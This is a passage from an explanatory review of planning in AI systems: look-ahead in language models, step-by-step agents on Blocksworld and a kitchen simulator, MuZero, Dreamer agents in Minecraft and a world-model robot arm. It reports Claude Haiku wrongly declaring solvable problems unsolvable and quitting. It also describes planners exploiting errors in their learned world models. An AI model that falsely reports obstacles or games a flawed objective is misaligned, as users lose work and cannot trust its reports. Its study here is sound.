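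Those models are tiny by 2026 standards, but some newer evidence also favours the breadcrumbs explanation. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) reports that in Google's Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less than features directly useful for the next token did to predicting tokens up to five places further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict later tokens of ordinary text from a model's activations. At eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

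These results are averages over text in which most words need no preparation, so they don't conflict with the rhyme experiment. The "rabbit" features look like pre-caching, because knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" hardly helps predict that it will begin with "His".

### Why training can fail to teach look-ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that the usual training method, teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to look ahead, even on an easy task. In teacher forcing, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct earlier tokens rather than from its own guesses.

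Their example is the path-star graph, in which several paths lead out from one central point. The model has to give the path that ends at a particular goal. Here is a small one with three paths:

```
5 → 2 → 8 → 3
5 → 9 → 4 → 7
5 → 1 → 6 → 0
```

The model receives the nine links in random order and has to go from 5 to 7. The answer is 5, 9, 4, 7. Working forwards, it would have to follow all three paths to see which one reaches the goal. Working backwards is much simpler, since only 4 leads to 7, only 9 leads to 4, and only 5 leads to 9. During training, the answer becomes three separate predictions:

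| Part of the answer the model sees | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | trace the path back from 7 |
| 5, 9 | 4 | find the link that starts at 9 |
| 5, 9, 4 | 7 | find the link that starts at 4 |

The last two predictions need no look-ahead, because the correct earlier tokens reveal the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its coach's unintended cues. Once the model has learned the shortcut, it can learn to trace the path backwards only from the first prediction. Training on that prediction rewards almost no partial progress, since a single wrong step usually produces the wrong first token. If the model had ten possible operations at each of three steps, there would be 10³ = 1,000 combinations and only one would work. The number of combinations grows exponentially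 with the length of the path.

The results matched this prediction. Models trained on up to 200,000 examples fitted their training data perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than choosing a path at random, or about one success in five when there were five paths. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, except on graphs with many paths, which were hard to train on.

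The models were capable of solving the task. When the researchers reversed the answers, so that the models had to write 7, 4, 9, 5, even those trained from scratch learned it. Hiding the correct earlier tokens during training also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models then couldn't even fit the training data.

This is a good argument that next-token training can miss a simple solution, but a weaker argument that language models can't look ahead. A reasoning model could write the path backwards in its reasoning and then copy it out in the right order. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept that written intermediate steps can make such tasks learnable. The effect of next-token training also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way on path-finding problems held a good deal of information about later tokens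 before writing the next one. In models trained on text from a formal grammar, this information was mostly about the next few tokens.

Something like the Clever Hans cheat could affect poetry too. A training text already contains the words "like a starving", so a model can learn to predict "rabbit" from them without learning to choose "like".

### Other models and other tasks

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for calling something planning. The model's internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which the paper calls forward planning, and to write earlier words that fit it, which the paper calls backward planning.

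Researchers tested Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The smallest models always chose "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. Switching off features for words such as "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", so a representation of the later word was influencing the earlier one.

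Couplets gave a weaker result. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words before the rhyme didn't make the new ending more likely. The models mostly began the second line with little preparation and retrieved the sound of the first line as they neared the end, which is close to improvisation. Hanna and Ameisen did find some planning for short phrases, such as "in the night".

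Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Qwen3, and reached the more positive conclusion that this kind of planning is universal. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in one and first lines ending in the other. Adding this difference to a model's activations steered it towards the second rhyme. For example, one version of Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead of "Soaring above where true joy will sing".

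To check for backward planning, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. All 23 models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the wording of the second line did point towards it. Hanna and Ameisen's test kept the first line and the steering in place, which may have hidden a small effect like this. But three words such as "in a golden" could be enough to suggest "light", and in the Gemma 2 model that Maar and colleagues examined most closely, the rhyme information mattered mainly towards the end of the line.

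The place where steering works also affects what it proves. In every model, Maar and colleagues could change the rhyme by steering at the last word of the first line. Steering there might only change which sound the model has to match, as if someone had edited the first line. Steering at the newline is closer to the rabbit experiment, and it had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

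Ma and Rui studied the newline in models with up to 70 billion parameters by replacing its activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, up to 63% of the lines then took the other rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 70B, almost none did, although a simple classifier could also read the coming rhyme from the newline. These two models didn't use that information at the newline, so being able to read a future word from a model's activations is poor evidence of a plan. Size alone doesn't explain the difference between the models.

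Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the newline effect in four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. A word injected at the newline usually became the first word of the line instead of the last. Replacing everything the newline carried changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Jacopin concludes that this limits where the effect occurs but does not refute the result in Claude, a far larger model.

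The best evidence that a model chooses a line's ending before starting the line therefore comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a couple of Gemma models. None of these experiments covers the leading models of 2026. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may encourage planning, because the model then has to continue from what it has already written.

### A word as the goal

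Even in the cases with the strongest evidence of planning, the target is a word or a sound, and the steps towards it are other words. Haiku doesn't have to represent where a rabbit is or what would happen if someone chased it. It also receives no observations while it writes, so a model could work towards "London" in "The truck has arrived in London" just as easily if the truck were still in Paris.

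## The same model writing a plan at once and acting step by step

Researchers can measure what acting adds to planning by giving one model the same problems in two ways, having it either write complete plans or take one action at a time and see each result. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. They tested it on 102 Blocksworld problems from the International Planning Competition, with a limit of 180 seconds per problem.

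In the direct version, Haiku wrote a whole plan from the PDDL description, and a validator checked it. If the plan was invalid, Haiku started again from the same prompt, with no information about the error. In the step-by-step version, Haiku worked inside a simulator that applied the PDDL rules. It could get a list of possible actions, carry one out, see the new state, and reset the blocks to their starting positions. Both versions ran without human intervention.

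| Method | Problems solved | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku, whole plans | 65 (63.7%) | 44,705 |
| Haiku, step by step | 68 (66.7%) | 254,796 |
| Fast Downward (classical planner) | 87 (85.3%) | – |

Acting step by step solved three more problems than writing the plan at once, but used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution. On the 49 problems that every method solved, the step-by-step plans were on average as long as those written at once or a little longer.

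### A gap of three problems

Göbel and colleagues ran each method only once per problem, so luck could easily explain the gap. Direct planning solved at least four problems that the step-by-step method failed, so the step-by-step method solved at least seven that direct planning failed. If the methods were equally good, and either was equally likely to be the one that solved each of those 11 problems, a split at least as uneven as seven to four would happen about 55% of the time.

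The result is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. If acting step by step solved 20 percentage points more of these problems, a gap of only three points would be unlikely. This applies to Haiku on Blocksworld, and a stronger model might behave differently.

In six of the step-by-step failures, Haiku declared the problem unsolvable and stopped before its time ran out. Direct planning solved four of these six problems. Haiku was wrong about all six, because any ordinary Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. The direct version had no way to give up, so it kept trying until the time limit. The comparison therefore partly reflects when each method stops, and a rule against stopping early might have helped the step-by-step method.

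Surprisingly, that method also solved three problems that both direct planning and Fast Downward failed to solve within the limit, one of them with a plan of 186 actions. A single run can't show whether it would solve them again.

### What the model learns from each result

Göbel and colleagues attribute the small gain to the kind of feedback Haiku received. After each action, the simulator returned the new state, whether the action had worked, and whether the goal was complete. This could show that the rules allowed Haiku to lift the yellow block, but Haiku had to work out whether lifting it brought the goal closer. A failed test gives a coding agent more direct help, because it might show that a function returned 12 instead of 15.

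This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Göbel and colleagues suggest including an estimate of the distance to the goal with each new state, which would be a fairer test. A simpler explanation is that each new state contained only information Haiku could have worked out beforehand, because Blocksworld actions always have the same effects and Haiku had read the rules. Seeing the state could correct Haiku's mistakes in tracking the blocks, but it couldn't reveal anything unexpected, such as a closed road.

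An earlier experiment compared several kinds of feedback. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each type and let it revise its answers for up to 15 rounds. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Feedback after a wrong answer | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld | Graph colouring |
|---|---|---|---|
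| None, one attempt only | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| GPT-4's own criticism | 55 | 0 | 2 |
| A checker's verdict of "wrong" | 60 | 10 | 38 |
| The first error, from a checker | 87 | 8 | 37 |
| Every error, from a checker | 83 | 6 | 34 |
| None, up to 15 fresh attempts with a checker | 68 | 9 | 40 |
| None, up to 25 fresh attempts with a checker | 72 | 14 | 44 |

In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct plans for disguised Blocksworld. It rejected only 24 of 155 correct plans for ordinary Blocksworld, where self-criticism helped. Haiku made a similar mistake when it exited early, ending attempts that could have succeeded.

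Göbel and colleagues cite this study as evidence that the gains come from repeated attempts with an outside checker, not from the content of the criticism. That is a fair summary of the results for graph colouring and disguised Blocksworld, but not for ordinary Blocksworld, where telling GPT-4 the first error raised its score to 87%, compared with 68% for 15 fresh attempts. With 100 problems, a 19-point gap is unlikely to be chance.

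This result also makes Göbel and colleagues' explanation less convincing. The checker's feedback to GPT-4 either identified the action that broke a rule or reported that the plan didn't reach the goal. Haiku got much the same information from the simulator but gained only three points. Haiku may have broken fewer rules to begin with, or repairing a complete plan may be easier than choosing each next step. The two studies used different models, problems and procedures, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

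### Cooking several things at once

Acting step by step made a much bigger difference in *Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues, 2025), which tested models in a simulated kitchen. One set of 100 problems involved making sandwiches and burgers from ingredients that were already cooked. In the other set, the agent also had to cook, fry or boil things. This takes time, so a good plan is to put the meat on the stove and cut the lettuce while it cooks. An attempt counted as a success only if it took no more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

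The models were already old by 2026. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved. The "whole plan" columns give the result from the better of two prompts.

| Model | Sequential tasks, whole plan | Sequential tasks, step by step | Overlapping tasks, whole plan | Overlapping tasks, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 47 | 1 | 11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 10 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
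| Claude 3 Haiku | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Only GPT-4o improved much when it was given the results of each step. Gemini 1.5 Flash did far worse step by step, apparently because it pursued the goal of the worked example in its prompt instead of its assigned goal.

GPT-4o gained 33 points on sequential tasks in Robotouille and Haiku gained three in Blocksworld, but the baselines were very different. In Robotouille, a model that wrote a whole plan had one attempt. In Blocksworld, Haiku made a median of 15 attempts on the problems that its direct version failed, with a validator checking each one. Blocksworld also appears in many texts, whereas Robotouille's kitchen has unfamiliar rules, so seeing the result of an action probably gave GPT-4o more new information.

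Even so, GPT-4o often failed to use its observations. More than half of its failures on overlapping tasks came from breaking the rule that each stove, fryer or cutting board holds only one item. Most failed attempts on those tasks ended with more than half of the necessary work undone. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues explained the rules in more detail on three of the tasks, GPT-4o broke this rule less often, but its success rate rose only from 30% to 40%, which was not statistically significant. The model also treated meat on a stove as cooked, even though the state description showed otherwise.

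Qwen3-235B, a newer model, also did better when it acted step by step. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the model solved none of the overlapping tasks with a single written plan and 31% with the ReAct loop. Two versions of the paper's own method reached 72% and 82%. These runs allowed three times the minimum number of steps, so the scores aren't comparable with GPT-4o's.

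### How small errors add up

An open-loop plan of 100 necessary steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only about 37% of the time. If the agent notices every error and can retry a failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance of completing all 100 steps then rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 99%.

That is a huge improvement, but it depends on the agent noticing and being able to undo every error. If it can do this for only a fraction r of its errors, the chance of getting through one step is

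0.99 + 0.01 × r × 0.99.

| Errors the agent notices and can undo | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| All | 99% |

In this calculation, an error that the agent can't undo is as harmful as one it doesn't notice. A robot that drops and breaks a glass sees the problem immediately, but trying again won't help. A truck driver can retrieve a package from the wrong warehouse only if someone notices the mistake.

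The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first. This is reasonable if a robot's gripper slipped by chance, but much less so if a model misunderstood a rule, because the model will probably misunderstand it again. If second attempts work only half the time, the chance of completing 100 steps falls from 99% to 61%, even when the agent notices every error. False alarms can lower that chance further, as when Haiku abandoned problems that it could have continued.

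Errors can also make later errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this with a task that required no planning. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But when answering immediately, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

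Sinha and colleagues then replaced earlier answers in the models' context with wrong ones. The more they replaced, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, so a model's own mistakes could make it less reliable later. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. This suggests the effect may be less serious in current reasoning models, although adding numbers is much simpler than most real tasks.

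Records of longer tasks give a different picture. The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. In February 2026, Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded by Gus Hamilton's analysis of data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. Hamilton used the formula

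S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)ᵏ),

where S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, λ sets the overall scale, and k describes how the risk changes. A value of 1 means constant risk, and a lower value means that the risk falls as the task goes on. The estimates for AI agents were mostly about 0.6.

This doesn't necessarily mean that agents become more careful. If some tasks are easy and others are hard, the agents still going after an hour will mostly be working on the easy ones. The average risk would then fall even if the risk within each task stayed constant.

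The choice of formula matters most when people need high reliability. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, then with constant risk it would reach 99% reliability on tasks of about nine minutes. With k = 0.6, it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. Another formula that fits the data slightly better gives a figure 20 times higher than Hamilton's, so Ord concludes that estimates at 99% reliability are deeply uncertain.

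### When the agent has to look for information

In Blocksworld and Robotouille, the model receives a full description of the state. If part of the environment is hidden, the agent also has to take actions just to find out what is there. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in 13 models. Each agent moved around a grid and discovered what a square contained only by visiting it. It had to complete several tasks in the right order, which it couldn't guess from general knowledge because the tasks had meaningless names.

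The researchers counted two kinds of error. An agent made an exploration error if it needed to find something new but moved no closer to an unvisited square, or kept revisiting the same squares. It made an exploitation error if it had already found what it needed but didn't move towards it. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task. Across the 13 models, the rate of exploration errors explained about 95% of the variation in success on a logarithmic scale, while exploitation errors explained less than 1%. This is partly a result of the test's design, since an agent can't reach a goal it never finds.

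Weaker models improved a lot when the researchers gave them an organised record of the squares and tasks they had already seen. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's rose from 51.9% to 88.9%. The agents could have put this record together themselves from earlier observations. So an agent can receive all the information it needs and still fail because it doesn't keep track of it. This may also have been part of Haiku's problem in Blocksworld.

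Other studies find that models stop exploring too early. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did consistently worse than simple programs that first explored and then used the best option they found. In one task, the models often settled on a fairly good point and spent most of their remaining attempts near it, without finding the best one.

Training can make this worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in simulated environments without a task and measured how many of the important places, objects and situations they discovered. The small model Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them. After reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks, it found 18.8%.

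## Planning with a learned model of the world: Minecraft and a robot arm

An agent can also predict what an action will do before carrying it out. In Blocksworld this is easy, because the PDDL rules give the exact result of every action. Nobody has written such rules for the pixels of a video game or the view from a robot's camera, so the agent has to learn from data to predict what the environment will do next, given an action. Researchers call this learned predictor a world model.

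An agent can use its world model when choosing an action, by comparing the predicted results of several options. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, searches in this way. Alternatively, an agent can practise inside the world model beforehand and learn a policy, which then reacts to each situation without looking ahead. Dreamer, an agent that learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, uses this method.

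### MuZero: searching without the rules

AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible moves, with the rules of each game built in. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with three learned functions:

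```
s     = h(observations so far)
r, s′ = g(s, a)
p, v  = f(s)
```

The function h turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, the hidden state s. Given s and a possible action a, g predicts the immediate reward r and the next hidden state s′. From any hidden state, f predicts how promising each next action is (p) and the total future reward (v). Training compares these predictions with what happened over the next few moves of recorded games and with the results of earlier searches. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or screen, so it can leave out anything that doesn't affect the predictions.

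To choose a move, MuZero builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising actions until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet. MuZero adds that position, estimates its value, and updates the average value of every action that led there. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

The search has to balance actions that look good against actions it has hardly tried. At each position, it follows the action with the highest score:

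score(a) = Q(a) + P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)) × c.

Q(a) is the average value found so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and P(a) is the probability that f gave the action. N is the number of times the search has tried any action from this position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried this one. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly with N. Suppose the search has tried two moves 100 times in total:

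| Move | Times tried | Q | P | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| B | 20 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.74 |

Move A has the better average, but the search tries B next because it has tried B fewer times. If B's average stays at 0.50, its bonus shrinks with each attempt, and after six more tries the search returns to A. After the simulations, MuZero picks its real move according to how often the search tried each one. It then waits for the result and searches again.

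MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. It outscored the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, planning with its learned model worked as well as planning with AlphaZero's perfect model, even when both programs searched for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than during training.

In Atari, however, extra search helped only slightly, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model may have been less accurate there. MuZero also played Atari games well with a single simulation, which means choosing actions by the policy alone. The policy had apparently learned much of what the search found during training, so MuZero no longer needed to look ahead before every action.

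### Twelve items to a diamond

Minecraft is a much longer task than Go. Each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world made of blocks. The player starts with nothing and has to obtain twelve kinds of item, ending with a diamond, which is rare and found deep underground.

The chain begins with logs from a tree, which the player turns into planks, sticks and a crafting table. The player uses these to make a wooden pickaxe, which can mine stone, and then uses the stone to make a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore. The player builds a furnace from more stone, smelts the ore into iron ingots, and combines the ingots with two sticks to make an iron pickaxe. The player needs this pickaxe to mine a diamond. A player who hasn't kept enough wood for the last two sticks has to go back for more.

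People with Minecraft experience take about 20 minutes. At 20 actions per second, that is 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, far too many to search through one by one.

### DreamerV3: practising in imagination

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first algorithm to find diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations or a hand-designed sequence of lessons. It has three neural networks: a world model that predicts what will happen, a critic that estimates how much reward will follow, and an actor, or policy, that chooses actions.

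The world model learns from the agent's own recorded play. An encoder compresses each image into a short code, and another part of the network tries to predict that code from earlier codes and actions, before it receives the image. Training minimises

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep.

L_pred measures errors in reconstructing the image and in predicting the reward and the end of the game. L_dyn measures how far the predicted code is from the actual one, and L_rep trains the encoder to produce codes that are easier to predict.

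The actor then practises without touching the game. Starting from a situation in the recordings, it chooses an action, the world model predicts the next code and the reward, and the process repeats for 15 steps. In Minecraft, that covers only three quarters of a second. The critic therefore estimates the rewards that would come later, and training combines the two:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ × [(1 − λ) × vₜ + λ × Rₜ₊₁].

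Here rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's estimate, γ = 0.997 is the discount factor and λ = 0.95 sets how much weight the rest of the imagined sequence gets. If the world model predicts that the game has ended, the calculation leaves out later rewards. Training makes an action more likely if the result is better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is worse.

In the real game, DreamerV3 samples each action from the actor, with no search. This still counts as planning in the sense used here, because the actor's rule for choosing actions was selected during training, before the game began, by comparing where different actions were predicted to lead.

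Even with the critic, DreamerV3 can't look 20 minutes ahead. With γ = 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps (50 seconds) away counts for about 5% of its value, and a diamond 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. The environment gives one point the first time the agent obtains each of the twelve items, so a closer reward is usually available. People chose which items to reward, but the agent had to discover how to get each one.

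The agent practised for 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of game time. Scientific American (2025) compared the roughly nine days Dreamer played before finding a diamond with the 20–30 minutes an expert takes. Nine days is about the length of a whole training run, with 64 copies of the game running at once. It includes learning the game from scratch, which the experts had already done.

All ten agents that Hafner and colleagues trained found at least one diamond during training. At the end of training, though, they found one in only 0.4% of games. Their average score was 9.1, or about nine of the twelve items, compared with 7.1 for the best alternative algorithm. The game was also somewhat easier than the version people play, because the agents received an exact count of everything they were carrying, could craft an item with a single command, and didn't have to hold a key down for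 long to break a block.

### Dreamer 4: learning only from recordings

Letting an untrained agent make millions of mistakes is harmless in Minecraft but could be dangerous with a robot. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) therefore trained a successor, Dreamer 4, entirely on recordings. They used 2,541 hours of Minecraft video from paid players, along with the players' mouse movements and key presses. The agent didn't play the game itself until its final test.

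Dreamer 4 begins by learning to predict video. Its training program mixes each compressed frame with random noise,

corrupted frame = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × true frame,

where τ is between 0 and 1. The network learns to recover the true frame from the corrupted one, the surrounding frames and the actions. To imagine a new frame, it starts from pure noise and cleans it up in four passes, which is fast enough to run at the game's normal speed on one graphics processor.

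The world model learned most of this from video alone. When the researchers supplied the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, its predictions improved 85% as much as with all the actions on one measure, and 100% as much on another. This matters because the internet has plenty of video but few records of which keys people pressed.

The researchers then trained the network to imitate the players' actions on 20 tasks, such as mining logs or crafting a furnace, and to predict when each task was complete. Finally, they improved the policy with reinforcement learning on imagined sequences, as in DreamerV3. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 hour-long games in which the agents obtained each item. The Gemma 3 agent is a Google vision-language model that the researchers fine-tuned to copy the players.

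| Item | Gemma 3 agent | Dreamer 4 before imagined practice | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
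| Iron ingot | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Imagined practice made little difference to the easy items, which the agent could already get by imitation. It helped most with items late in the chain, raising the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. This increase is better evidence for the method than the diamonds, which the agent found in only seven games.

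The last step, finding a diamond, is by far the hardest. Only about 2.4% of the games in which Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe ended with a diamond. One reason may be the agent's short memory. The network uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so an agent looking for a rare block underground has no record of where it dug a minute ago. When it did find a diamond, it took 20.7 minutes on average, about as long as an experienced person.

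Dreamer 4 also had help with the order of the steps. During the test, it received a fixed list of 25 prompts, starting with mining 10 logs, crafting 20 planks and crafting a crafting table, and ending with the diamond. People had chosen these steps, including making a furnace, and the agent worked out the mouse movements and key presses for each one. Hafner and colleagues list discovering such subgoals automatically as future work.

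The diamond rates of DreamerV3 (0.4%) and Dreamer 4 (0.7%) are not directly comparable because the two systems learned and played under different conditions. DreamerV3 learned by playing, had no prompts during the game and had 30 minutes to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 never practised in the real game, had to use the game's menus with a mouse, and had an hour.

### Language models in Minecraft

A language model can supply the high-level steps that Dreamer 4 received from people. *Voyager* (2023) describes an early agent of this kind, in which GPT-4 chose what to attempt next and wrote programs to do it. Voyager saved working programs in a library and reused them later, including in newly generated worlds. It improved by collecting programs, without changing GPT-4's parameters.

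According to Hafner and colleagues, Voyager got about as far along the chain of items as DreamerV3. But its programs used commands that engineers had already built for Minecraft, so GPT-4 never had to control the mouse or interpret the pixels. Voyager is evidence that a language model can decide what to do in Minecraft, but DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are better evidence that an agent can learn how to carry it out.

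Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) is a more general agent than Voyager, which relied on commands made for one game. SIMA 2 builds on the company's Gemini model and works in many virtual worlds.

### A robot arm with a picture of the goal

On a real robot, an agent can use a world model to choose each movement just before making it. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) did this at Meta with V-JEPA 2-AC. A person gives the system a photograph of the result they want, such as a cup in the robot's gripper. The system then looks for the movement that should make the camera's view most like the photograph.

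V-JEPA 2-AC compares images by their features rather than pixel by pixel, because a shadow can change thousands of pixels without affecting the task. The researchers first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the features of the missing parts. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this approach as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant instead of reconstructing every detail. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) applies a similar idea to Dreamer and tests it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft.

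Internet video doesn't include a robot's commands, so the researchers added a second network that predicts how an action changes the features. They trained it on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failures, and the training used no labels for the task or for success. None of the recordings came from the two laboratories where the researchers later tested the system.

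For a sequence of actions a₁, …, a_T, the planner minimises

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁.

Here z contains the features of the current camera image, s is the position of the robot's hand and gripper, and P predicts the features after the actions. The bars with the subscript 1 denote the sum of the absolute differences. For example, if the predicted features were (0.2, 0.9) and the goal features were (0.5, 0.7), the result would be 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. The real feature maps have about 360,000 numbers.

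The planner can't try every possible movement, so it uses the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples movements and concentrates on the best ones:

```
repeat 10 times:
    sample 800 action sequences
    predict the features each would lead to
    keep the sequences that end closest to the goal
    fit the next round of samples to those sequences
carry out the first action of the average sequence
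take a new picture and plan again
```

Planning again after every action makes this closed-loop execution. If the cup slips, the next picture shows it, and the planner starts from there.

The researchers compared the system with Octo, a network they had trained to copy movements from the Droid recordings. The table gives the percentage of 20 trials that succeeded, with ten trials in each laboratory.

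| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 65 | 15 |
| Grasp a box | 25 | 0 |
| Move while holding a cup | 75 | 15 |
| Move while holding a box | 75 | 70 |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80 | 15 |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65 | 10 |

V-JEPA 2-AC was clearly better at most tasks, although 20 trials are too few to give precise success rates. It grasped a box in only 25% of trials but placed one in 65%, which is odd because placing a box involves grasping it. The grasping test may have been stricter, or some of the difference may be luck.

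Assran and colleagues also tried planning with Cosmos, a world model from Nvidia that generates video. Planning with Cosmos took four minutes per action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, even though V-JEPA 2-AC evaluated ten times as many possibilities. With Cosmos, the arm reached its target position in 80% of trials but never completed a pick-and-place task. V-JEPA 2-AC was still very slow, needing nearly five minutes of planning for a pick-and-place task such as moving a cup, which took up to 18 actions.

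In that comparison, both systems predicted only one action ahead. This is enough to move towards a nearby goal, but picking up a cup and placing it elsewhere requires moving towards the cup first, even if that means moving away from the destination. The researchers therefore gave the system three photographs to work towards in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place. The system spent 4 actions on the first, 10 on the second and 4 on the third. As in Dreamer 4, people had divided the task into steps. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the system had to infer the robot's directions of movement from the image.

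### When a planner exploits its model's mistakes

A planner looks for actions with good predicted results, but some actions look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good actions, and each prediction has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best-looking action will seem about 2.5 points better than it is. With 1,000 actions, it will seem about 3.2 points better. If some actions really are better, a wider search is more likely to find them, but it is also more likely to find large errors.

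This is called model exploitation, and it gets worse if a policy trains for a long time in the same faulty world model. In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026), researchers trained policies for a team battle game with ten heroes, using imagined games of 1,400 time steps. Other agents of this type usually imagine 15 to 20 steps, because small errors build up over longer sequences. One policy trained only on imagined games won 70.2% of its real games when playing on one of the two sides. But at one stage, every attempt to continue training made the win rate in the real game fall to almost zero within a handful of updates, while results inside the world model kept improving.

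The solution was to let the policy play real games and retrain the world model on those games, an approach known as Dyna that dates from 1991. This corrects the world model in the situations the policy reaches, including those where the policy was exploiting an error in the model. With the policy's training unchanged, retraining the world model raised the real win rate by 9.2 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval of 3.5 to 14.7.

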